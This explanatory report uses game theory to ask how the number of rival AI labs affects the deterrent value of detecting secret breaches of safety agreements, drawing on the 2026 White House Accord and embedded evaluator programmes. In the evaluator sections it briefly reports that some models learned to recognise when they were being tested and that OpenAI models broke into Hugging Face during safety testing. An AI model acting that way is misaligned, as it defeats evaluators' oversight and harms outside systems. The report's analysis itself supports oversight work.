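# How the number of rival AI labs changes the deterrent value of detection

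## When does the chance of being caught stop a lab from cheating?

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, staff and investors, but a serious accident at one could harm the others along with everybody else. So they sometimes promise one another, or a government, to take precautions such as testing models before release or limiting the speed of development. A safety agreement is any such shared commitment, whether voluntary or legally binding. A lab here means any company or state project that trains AI models at or near the most capable level.

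Defecting from a safety agreement means breaking it while appearing to keep it, which is harder to deal with than leaving openly. For example, a lab might show inspectors one training run and carry out a second in a data centre they do not know about. The risk of being caught helps deter this, but it is not obvious whether that deterrent gets stronger or weaker as the number of labs grows. With twelve labs instead of three, an inspector has less time for each, but a cheating lab also has eleven rivals, rather than two, with a reason to look for violations.

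### Why a lab that wants the agreement may still break it

Even a lab that sincerely wants a slowdown can be tempted to cheat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities and warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Other lab leaders called for a slowdown the same month, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition and the profit motive among the obstacles.

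The economist Li Gan models this tension in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake, and each lab counts only its own part of that loss. When three labs race, going from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months. Under a common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit, it takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 6 percent. The 75 percent is an input Gan took from a forecasting group's worked example, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size.

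If all three labs adopt the common rule, they slow down together and their odds of winning don't change. As Gan points out, a lab can then improve its own odds by secretly speeding up while the others stay slow. A lab that suspects the others of cheating also has a reason to cheat, because complying alone would mean giving up its position for little safety. In this model, if only one lab keeps to the slow pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the world gets about 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would have brought.

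### The condition

In a simple example, two labs, A and B, agree to spend three months testing each new model before building on it. The table shows how much the year is worth to each lab, with A's figure first. The units are arbitrary and combine money, standing and safety.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 100, 100 | 50, 130 |
| **A defects** | 130, 50 | 60, 60 |

Both labs prefer complying together (100 each) to an open race (60 each). But A does better by defecting whatever B does, because it gets 130 instead of 100 if B complies and 60 instead of 50 if B defects. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without any chance of detection, both labs defect.

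A defection is detected when someone who can respond learns of it. Suppose lab A skips its tests, hoping for a payoff of 130. Lab B finds out and skips its own tests too, which leaves A with only 60. This is collective punishment, because B's response ends cooperation for everyone, including B. Targeted punishment, such as a fine of 20, falls only on the defector.

- **The gain, G**, is what A gets from defecting unnoticed, over and above what it would get from complying. Here it is 130 − 100 = 30.
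- **The loss, L**, is how much worse off A is when B finds out than when B does not. With collective punishment alone it is 130 − 60 = 70, and with the fine on top it is 90.
- **The detection probability, p**, is the chance that someone detects a given lab's defection within a year.

If A defects, it can expect 130 − p × L. If it complies, it gets 100. So the chance of being caught stops A from cheating when

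**p × L > G**

The left-hand side is the deterrent value of detection, which is how much the prospect of being caught lowers a lab's expected payoff from defecting. When p = 0.4, the deterrent value with collective punishment alone is 28, slightly less than the gain of 30, so A cheats. Adding the fine raises the deterrent value to 36, so A complies.

If the loss arrives a year after the gain, A will give it less weight. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight A gives to a loss one year away. With δ = 0.8, a loss of 90 next year counts as 72 today. The deterrent value falls to 28.8 and A goes back to cheating, even though the fine and the inspections haven't changed.

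Among other simplifications, the example assumes that A is indifferent to risk and knows p. In practice, only A's belief about p can influence its choice, so even an excellent surveillance programme does not deter labs that have not heard of it.

Cheating counts as detected only when someone who can impose a loss on A learns of it. An engineer at A who knows about the skipped tests cannot impose a loss, so the engineer's knowledge alone is not detection. Detection happens when the engineer tells B, a regulator, or an inspector (an outside body with access to labs to check compliance) whose findings reach somebody with power to act. A discovery that stays in a confidential file does not increase p.

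From here on, this report assumes that accusations are correct unless otherwise stated. Real inspectors make mistakes, and false accusations weaken deterrence because a lab can be punished even if it complies. If a compliant lab faces a chance f of a false accusation, and a false accusation hurts as much as a true one, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − f) × L > G. An inspector who accuses compliant labs as often as cheating ones therefore has no deterrent value, however many cheating labs it catches.

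### Certainty against severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection (p) deters as much as doubling the loss (L). In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker reasoned that because catching offenders costs a state more than fining them, it could save money by catching fewer and fining them more. He also saw that the two approaches are equivalent only for people who are neutral about risk. Offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of capture than to a proportionally heavier sentence.

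The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on deterring crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found that a higher perceived chance of being caught deters crime fairly consistently, while lengthening already long prison sentences adds little deterrence.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI labs. Nagin's evidence is mainly about individuals, many of them young and acting on impulse, whereas a company with a legal department and a financial model may actually multiply the penalty by the chance of being caught. If so, severity should matter more to labs than to individual offenders. Certainty may still matter more than severity for two reasons. First, penalties are limited, because a lab cannot lose more than it has and a government may be unwilling to ruin a company it regards as a national asset. Second, penalties can come too late. The race in Gan's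 model lasts 18 months, so a penalty that takes a year to trigger and another year to impose arrives after someone has won. Making that penalty larger does not improve deterrence, though detecting the defection sooner might.

### Where the number of labs comes in

Let N be the number of labs party to the agreement. The condition does not include N, but p, L and G can all depend on it. In the starting case, p = 0.4, L = 90 and G = 30, so the condition holds because the deterrent value, pL, is 36 and the gain is 30.

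As more labs join, the chance of detection can rise or fall. A fixed staff of inspectors has less time for each lab, but more rivals and insiders might notice cheating. If the net effect lowers p from 0.4 to 0.3, the deterrent value drops to 27 and the agreement fails.

N also changes the gain. Pulling ahead of five rivals may be worth more than pulling ahead of one, or less if the market is already crowded. In Gan's model, more labs make each lab race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. Suppose an unnoticed defection is now worth 150 to A. The gain rises by 20, to 50, and the loss also rises by 20, to 110, because a caught lab has more to forfeit. But A faces that extra loss only four times in ten, so the deterrent value rises by only 8, to 44, which is less than the gain, and A cheats. Whenever detection is less than certain, a bigger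 prize weakens deterrence, even if a caught lab loses the whole prize.

Most of L comes from how the other labs respond. With two labs, B has good reason to retaliate, because it earns 50 by complying alone and 60 by racing. With six, one cheater may hardly hurt the rest. If each of the five honest labs still earns 90 under the agreement, returning to an open race would reduce that to 60, so they may well keep complying. The caught lab then loses only its fine of 20, which makes L 20 and the deterrent value 8. But one exposed defection may instead persuade the others that the agreement is over, and a lab that expects it to collapse anyway has no cooperation left to lose by cheating first.

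These effects may work in different directions. The algebra alone can't determine which is largest, because that depends on who the labs are and what they have agreed to.

### The parties in December 2026

The closest thing to a general safety agreement among leading labs is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). President Donald Trump signed it with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises reporting that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft.

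It commits each company to four layers of control, which Gan lists. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. An internal team makes sure the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards.

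The Accord itself contained no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting that reviews compliance, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

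The Accord is weak on every term in the condition that deters cheating. It contains no penalties, so L has to come from embarrassment, customers or a government that decides to legislate after all. Trump called the pledges "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over them (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Gan notes that the companies do not have to publish their audit results. An auditor could uncover a breach and tell the board committee of the company that committed it, without rivals or officials finding out. The board could act on the finding, but it might not impose a loss on its own company.

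Labs may also gain little from breaking the Accord, because it demands little of them. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already doing some of what it requires or had promised to. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, so a lab that doubles its pace of development has not broken it. In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still reduce risk somewhat by making labs put more effort into safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs' catastrophe risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to about 4 percent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

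Six companies signed, but they don't include every rival lab, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. Nvidia trains some models, but it also sells hardware to the other five, which gives it different reasons to cheat and a different view of who else might be cheating. Microsoft and Amazon sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the White House lunch but did not sign, as Stan reported. Both develop models and supply computing power to labs that did sign. No Chinese lab signed either; the leading ones include Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but that agreement doesn't set a safety standard for Chinese labs.

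| Where the line falls | Who is inside it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories that are mainly rival labs | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) | 5 |
| All signatories of the Accord | The five above and Nvidia | 6 |
| Large American developers, signed or not | The five above, Amazon and Microsoft | 7 |
| American and leading Chinese developers | The seven above, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu | 12 |

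The last figure is uncertain. Someone who counts only labs within a few months of the best model might exclude half the list, while someone worried about the next two years might add to it. Trump, for example, said that the United States was "leading by a lot" when he unveiled a government chatbot on the day of the Accord, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Gan's model includes only three labs.

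Which labs to count also depends on the term of the condition. For the chance of detection, N is 6, because the Accord's auditors have six companies to examine. But the gain from cheating depends on every lab in the race, so labs that didn't sign can make defection more tempting for those that did. An American lab considering a secret shortcut, for example, may be thinking less about the other signatories than about DeepSeek.

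## Do more labs mean less scrutiny of each one?

A proper inspection of an AI lab takes skilled people and a lot of their time, so an inspector can carry out only so many a year. Call that number B. If the inspector picks B of the N labs at random, each lab has a B/N chance of a visit. Suppose that B is 2 and that a full inspection of a cheating lab uncovers the violation 60 percent of the time. The yearly chance that inspectors catch a given cheater is then

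**p = 0.6 × B/N**

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a defecting lab gains 30 if nobody notices and loses 90 if somebody does.

| Labs (N) | Chance of an inspection | Chance of being caught (p) | Deterrent value (p × 90) | Loss that would outweigh a gain of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 40% | 36 | more than 75 |
| 6 | 33% | 20% | 18 | more than 150 |
| 12 | 17% | 10% | 9 | more than 300 |

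Two inspections a year are enough to deter three labs. Adding a fourth lab lowers p to 30 percent and the deterrent value to 27, which gives all four a reason to cheat. To deter twelve labs, the inspector would need seven inspections a year. With only two, the penalty would have to exceed 300, which is more than twice what a lab earns in a year of unnoticed cheating.

### Why the inspector should choose at random

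Suppose the inspector visits three labs in a fixed rotation, two a year. Each year one lab knows it won't be visited, so it cheats. If the inspector still visits two labs a year but picks them at random, each lab faces a 40 percent chance of being caught, and all three comply.

Game theorists call these problems inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from arms control in the 1960s to auditing and environmental surveillance. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing to cases where the party that produces the data may be trying to pass. Avenhaus adds that inspectors usually have the resources for only partial verification, so they must plan for a violator who acts strategically.

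The simplest version has one inspector and one lab. The lab complies if the inspector always visits, which makes the visits seem a waste of money, but it cheats if the inspector never visits. So the inspector does best to visit unpredictably, at a rate that makes cheating unprofitable. In the example, a cheating lab loses 0.6 × 90 = 54 on average from a visit, so the lab complies if the chance of a visit exceeds 30/54, or about 56 percent.

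With several labs, the inspector also has to decide how to divide the staff. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) models an inspector who distributes staff among facilities in several countries that each act in their own interest. The paper gives a method for finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice.

Dividing inspections equally among labs can deter fewer of them than concentrating on some. With six labs and two inspections, an equal division gives each lab a 33 percent chance of a visit, well below the 56 percent needed to deter it, so all six cheat. If the inspector draws only from labs A, B and C, each of them has a 67 percent chance of a visit and complies. The other three are free to cheat, but deterring three labs is still better than deterring none.

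### When several labs cheat at once

Dilution occurs even if every lab is honest, because the inspector has to visit honest labs too. Cheating adds a second problem, enforcement swamping. The people who investigate suspicious findings and impose penalties can handle only so many cases, so if several labs cheat in the same year, each is less likely to be punished, which tempts others to cheat too.

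*Dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) models the effect for crime and suggests that it may also matter for management and regulation. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) explains it with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, breaking it carries a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If Al alone breaks the rule, he is certain to pay $15, so he prefers to obey. If both break it, each has a one-in-two chance of paying, for an average cost of $7.50, so both prefer to disobey. When Al moves first, he can predict that Bob will copy him, so both break the rule.

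The number of labs matters for the same reason. Suppose a regulator learns of every violation but can pursue only one case a year, and cheating gains a lab 30 however many others cheat. A lone cheater loses 90. If six labs cheat, each loses 15 on average, so cheating pays. With only three labs, each loses 30 on average even if all of them cheat, which cancels the gain. Six labs might all comply or all cheat under the same rules and regulator, depending on what each expects the others to do. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) found that such multiple equilibria arise naturally when authorities set their enforcement resources in advance and cannot expand them afterwards.

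One remedy is more capacity to punish. If the authorities could punish both Al and Bob, both would obey, and the authorities would end up punishing nobody. A temporary increase in capacity can also have lasting effects if it tips the group into compliance.

Kleiman and Kilmer's other remedy needs no extra capacity. The authorities announce that they will punish Al if both men break the rule. Al is now certain to be punished if he breaks it, so he obeys. That leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so he obeys too. In theory this works for any number of people, since nobody wants to be the first to break the rule. In practice, Kleiman recommends "dynamic concentration", in which the authorities focus on a few offenders until they comply, then use the freed capacity to take on more.

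This remedy fits AI labs only in part. The chain depends on each lab trusting that the labs above it on the list will comply. If the top lab cheats anyway, perhaps because it values the prize more than the regulator assumed, the regulator uses its one case for the year on that lab and the next lab is safe. The authorities in Kleiman's example also know who broke the rule, whereas finding out is much of the difficulty with AI labs. A regulator can publish the order in which it will punish labs, but if it publishes the order in which it will inspect them, the labs at the bottom will know they can relax. Concentrating enforcement also frees less capacity with AI labs, because an inspector has to keep visiting labs that comply.

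There is still a case for acting early. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) found in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that when the rewards of illicit trade are rising, enforcement does more good before the market has grown than after. If the rewards of getting ahead in AI are rising too, inspectors may have more effect now than the same number would in a few years.

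### How much information a large group needs

Inspections are only one way to learn what labs are doing. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, asked more generally how much information a group needs to keep cooperating. Their players interact repeatedly, and each sometimes does the wrong thing by accident.

They measure information by channel capacity, C, a concept from communication theory. C is the most that a signal can be expected to reduce uncertainty about what the players did. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A report on whether each of twelve labs kept the rules can carry twelve bits, or one per lab. A single statement that "the industry" kept or broke the rules carries at most one bit, or a twelfth of a bit per lab. If inspectors examine two of the twelve labs and publish accurate results, they provide about two bits, or a sixth of a bit per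 lab, which is again B/N.

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that cooperation is impossible when

**(1 − δ) × N / C**

is large. Here δ is the discount factor, so 1 − δ measures how impatient the players are, and C/N is the information available per player. Cooperation fails when there is too little information per player relative to their impatience, and most players then do roughly what suits them in the short run. If C stays fixed, doubling the number of labs does as much harm to this ratio as doubling their impatience.

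When a signal contains little information about a lab, it looks much the same whatever that lab does, so punishments based on it barely deter. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion using tools that computer scientists developed to protect privacy. If a signal hides what each individual did, it also protects cheaters.

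The result depends on accidental violations. Without them, a single alarm that went off whenever anyone cheated could keep a group of any size compliant. But suppose each compliant lab accidentally breaks a rule in 5 percent of years. Accidents would then set off the alarm in 14 percent of years with three labs and in 46 percent with twelve.

False alarms are a serious problem for collective punishment. If twelve labs resumed the race after every alarm, their agreement would be unlikely to survive two years. They could instead resume it only when at least three labs set off alarms in the same year, which false alarms alone would cause in just 2 percent of years. But a lab that cheats would then raise the chance of a collapse only from 2 to 10 percent. If the lab loses 70 from a collapse, as in the two-lab example, the deterrent value is less than 6, far below the 30 it gains by cheating.

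Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a general version of this. Under collective punishment, the patience that cooperation requires, measured by 1/(1 − δ), grows exponentially with the number of players. Better information does not solve the problem, because even if everyone could see exactly what each lab had done, the group could still only punish everybody or nobody, and most of that detail would go unused. Under targeted punishment, the required patience grows only slightly faster than N/C.

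They cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members, as a real example of targeted punishment. It monitors each member's sales and can search a cheater's premises, impound the syrup and impose fines. Fear that the whole cartel will collapse doesn't seem to be why its members comply.

The theory also supports random inspections. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2021 version of *Repeated Games with Many Players*, the group picks a few players at random after everyone has acted and publishes what those players did. In large groups, no other way of gathering the same amount of information works much better.

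These theorems concern large groups, so they shouldn't be used to set a maximum number of labs. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a formula for the largest average temptation to cheat that cooperation could withstand. For six labs, two perfect inspections a year, δ = 0.8 and a 5 percent accident rate, the formula gives about 24 times the range of possible payoffs, so it rules nothing out. The theorems are better evidence that more labs make cooperation harder to sustain than that six labs are too many.

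### The evaluators at work in late 2026

In the random-audit model, everyone sees the results, but evaluators of AI labs work under tighter restrictions. Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The six-person METR team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes but can require it to redact certain sensitive information.

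METR shared its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. When a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information could speed up other developers, and accepted that its absence makes METR's work hard to verify.

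Rivals therefore have to take METR's word for much of what it found. That may be enough if they trust METR, but if Anthropic disputed an accusation, they would have less evidence for judging the dispute. More competitors could worsen this problem, since a lab with more rivals has more companies to keep its secrets from.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

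- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and use inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that the team may publicly explain the limits of its access.
- **Transluce** has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026).

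NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge.

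Little of this work is aimed at finding defection. Apollo Research studies how models behave, and Transluce studies the quality of tests. Their staff might come across a hidden training run, but nobody has asked them to look for one. So the value of B for catching cheats is smaller than you would expect from the number of evaluators.

Evaluators were already struggling before these programmes began. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described testers who had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Large tests were becoming too expensive to run, and some models had learned to recognise when they were being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

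Shallow inspections are a poor way for a small staff to cover more labs. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, including the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Suppose the inspectors in the example replaced their two full inspections with four shallow ones, each with a 20 percent chance of finding a violation. The chance of catching a cheater among six labs would fall from 20 to 13 percent.

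### Can scrutiny keep up with the number of labs?

B can grow with N if each lab pays for its own inspection, whereas the dilution argument assumes that B stays fixed. At two inspections for every three labs, p stays at 40 percent however many labs join. The Accord works roughly this way, because each company has to hire an auditor. Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. A team of six at each of twelve labs would be only 72 people. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

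Paying 72 people may be easier than finding that many with the right skills, or getting them to report bad news about whoever pays them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. If depending on a client cut the share of violations that an auditor finds and reports from 60 to 30 percent, it would do as much damage as doubling the number of labs. A common fund that assigned auditors to labs could avoid some of this, because a lab could not replace an auditor it disliked.

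Inspectors can also concentrate on the labs with the most to gain from cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example with one seller, who is tempted to supply poor goods, and any number of buyers, who have no reason to cheat, so only the seller needs watching. Likewise, if only three of twelve labs could profit from a secret shortcut, two inspections a year would give each of them a 40 percent chance of being caught.

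A lab in fifth place may be more willing to take risks than the leader, and if it knows that inspectors ignore labs of its size, it can use that freedom to catch up. Inspectors could make this less likely by occasionally visiting smaller labs and updating the list of labs they focus on as the labs' positions change. This is probably the best use of a small budget, but it works only if inspectors can tell which labs are close to the lead.

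More labs also give inspectors more to compare. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable. If five labs spend about eight weeks testing a new model and a sixth spends two, an inspector has reason to examine the sixth first.

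However, most of this benefit comes from the first few labs. Suppose that honest labs' testing times have a standard deviation of one week. The gap between one honest lab and the average of the others then has a standard deviation of 1.22 weeks among three labs and 1.04 weeks among twelve. Adding nine labs reduces the noise by about 15 percent but cuts each lab's chance of a random inspection by three-quarters. Comparison can't make up the difference just by improving the inspections, because two perfect inspections would still catch a cheater among twelve labs only 17 percent of the time.

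Comparison helps much more if it determines where inspectors go. If routine reports from all twelve labs led inspectors to the cheating one 70 percent of the time, p would be 42 percent, slightly higher than with random visits to three labs. But the reports would have to be comparable, and Anthropic notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A careful cheater could also submit ordinary-looking figures. And if most labs skipped the same tests, a lab that still ran them would be the one to stand out.

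## Do more labs mean more observers and more leaks?

Inspectors are not the only people who might catch a cheating lab. Its rivals test its models, interview its researchers for jobs and buy chips from the same suppliers. Suppose each rival has a chance q of noticing a given defection within a year and reporting it, and that what one rival notices has no bearing on what the others notice. A lab has N − 1 rivals. The chance that they all miss the defection is (1 − q)^(N−1), so the chance that at least one reports it is

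**1 − (1 − q)^(N−1)**

If q is, for illustration, 5 percent, the chance that rivals catch a cheater is 5 percent with two labs, 10 percent with three, 23 percent with six and 43 percent with twelve. Each new lab adds a little less than the one before, because the others would have reported some of what it notices. But the chance still rises with each lab, while a fixed staff of inspectors becomes less likely to catch a cheater. Two inspections a year catch a cheater about four times as often as rivals do when there are three labs, but only about a quarter as often when there are twelve.

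### Rivals that see the same things

The formula works only if rivals notice things independently, and often they don't. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to find a secret data centre or training run without the suspect's permission. Satellites can pick up the heat from AI chips, and electricity use, customs records and large payments can also reveal a data centre. But a twelfth lab that buys the same satellite images as the other eleven learns nothing they don't already know. The evasions the paper describes, such as building underground or inside a power plant, also work against every observer at once.

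In the extreme case, all the rivals rely on the same signal, which has a 5 percent chance of revealing the defection. The chance that any of them notices is then 5 percent, whether there are two labs or twelve.

Rivals learn some things more independently of one another. One lab might hear something odd from a job applicant, and another might recognise its own unpublished technique in a competitor's model. A lab hiding a violation would have to guard against each of these separately. The public behaviour of a released model provides partly independent evidence, since every rival can test the model but they may run different tests.

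International proposals tend to rely on shared signals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would find AI chips by combining supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence and whistleblowers. The two leading countries would also verify compliance independently. A few capable intelligence agencies would do most of the monitoring, so a thirteenth member would probably add little to detection.

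Rivals also have limited attention. A lab's small team for studying competitors can study one closely or eleven superficially. Suppose each rival's chance of noticing a given defection falls from 5 percent with two labs to one-eleventh of that with twelve. The chance that at least one of the eleven notices is still about 5 percent, the same as with a single shared signal. More rivals raise the chance of detection only if they bring more total effort or different sources of information.

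### Leaving the report to someone else

A lab that notices a violation may also keep quiet. Accusing a competitor can reveal how the lab found out, and it invites a lawsuit or a counter-accusation. Every honest lab benefits from the accusation but only the accuser takes these risks, so each has a reason to leave it to somebody else.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. *Let George Do It* describes it as a game where each player can make a sacrifice to provide something that benefits all of them. One volunteer is enough. Suppose each observer gains b if anyone reports, and anyone who reports loses c. An observer who reports gets b − c for certain. An observer who stays silent gets b if someone else reports and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally attractive when the chance that nobody else reports is c/b. If that chance were higher,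 everyone would report, and if it were lower, nobody would.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each of m observers therefore stays silent with a probability that makes the other m − 1 all silent c/b of the time. The chance that nobody reports at all is

**(c/b)^(m/(m−1))**

The table uses a cost that is a fifth of the benefit and assumes that every rival has seen the violation.

| Labs | Observers (m) | Chance that a given observer reports | Chance that nobody reports |
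|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 6 | 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 12 | 11 | 15% | 17% |

With only two labs, the cheater's one rival can't rely on anyone else to report, so it always does. As the number of observers grows, the chance that nobody reports rises toward 20 percent but never exceeds it. Even with twelve labs, if all the cheater's rivals have seen a violation, at least one reports it about five times in six.

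Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, confirmed that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but experiments have not supported the prediction that larger groups more often end up with no volunteer.

The dilemma also matters less if rivals notice violations independently. Suppose one of eleven rivals spots a violation and knows that each of the other ten had only a 5 percent chance of spotting it. There is a 60 percent chance that none of them did, which is well above 20 percent, so the rival does better to report. Waiting for someone else makes sense mainly when every rival has seen the same thing, and in that case the extra observers already add little. With twelve labs and one shared signal, free riding cuts the rivals' contribution from 5 percent to about 4 percent, after the loss of independence has already cut it from 43 percent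 to 5 percent.

An agreement could reduce the problem by making reporting less burdensome, for instance with a confidential channel. If the burden of reporting fell from a fifth of the benefit to a twentieth, the chance that five observers all stayed silent would drop from 13 to 2 percent.

A rival is harder to deal with if it would rather use what it knows than reveal it. A lab that discovers a competitor's secret training run can quietly start its own and blame the competitor if anyone finds out. It may even prefer that the other labs keep complying. The rival's secret run does some harm to the original cheater, but the cheater may not realize that the harm came from being detected, so the prospect of it does little to deter cheating.

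Rivals may also make false accusations, because they gain when a competitor has to stop and answer questions. If each rival has a 1 percent chance of wrongly accusing a given compliant lab in a year, a compliant lab with eleven rivals has about a 10 percent chance of being falsely accused that year. Regulators can ignore accusations made without evidence, but they would then also ignore honest rivals who can't prove what they suspect.

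### Leaks from inside the cheating lab

Rivals have to infer that a lab is cheating, but the people who work there know. A leak channel is any route by which an insider's knowledge of a defection gets out, such as a whistleblower, a departing employee or a supplier.

Many leaks have little to do with the number of labs. Whether an engineer goes to a regulator depends on how many colleagues share the secret, how strongly they object to it and what happens to people who talk. More labs could make such leaks rarer. If the same pool of researchers is spread over twelve labs instead of three, each lab has fewer people who might talk. Wasil and colleagues list keeping an organisation small as one way to evade whistleblowers.

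Other channels do depend on N. An engineer who expects to lose their job for speaking out has more places to go if there are eleven other employers. A researcher who changes labs takes knowledge along, and the new employer can ask about it. But each lab doesn't lose six times as many people when there are twelve labs as when there are two. Much of the effect is that the same leavers spread across more employers, so leaks through departing staff probably grow more slowly than the number of labs.

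A company that sells computing power to every lab could notice that one of them has bought far more than its declared projects need. But it is only one observer, however many labs it serves, and it would lose business by accusing a customer. More labs may help a little by making the supplier less dependent on each one. An investor with stakes in several labs has a clearer interest than the supplier in preserving the agreement, but may know only what the labs choose to disclose.

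### How long do secrets last?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on leaks in order to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. If k people know a secret and each has a chance r of exposing it in a given year, Grimes puts the chance of exposure within t years at

**1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − r)^k))**

When few people know the secret, the exponent is close to −r × k × t, so doubling the number who know has about the same effect as doubling the time. Grimes assumes that any single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes the secret.

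Grimes estimated r from three secrets that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden revealed internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA); Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and Frederic Whitehurst exposed bad forensic science at the FBI.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years to exposure | Yearly leak chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
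| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | about 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | about 4 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | about 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5 percent chance of exposure. A hidden training run would need far fewer people. If 200 people at a lab knew of one, the chance of a leak within a year would be less than 0.1 percent at the lowest rate and about 5 percent at the FBI rate.

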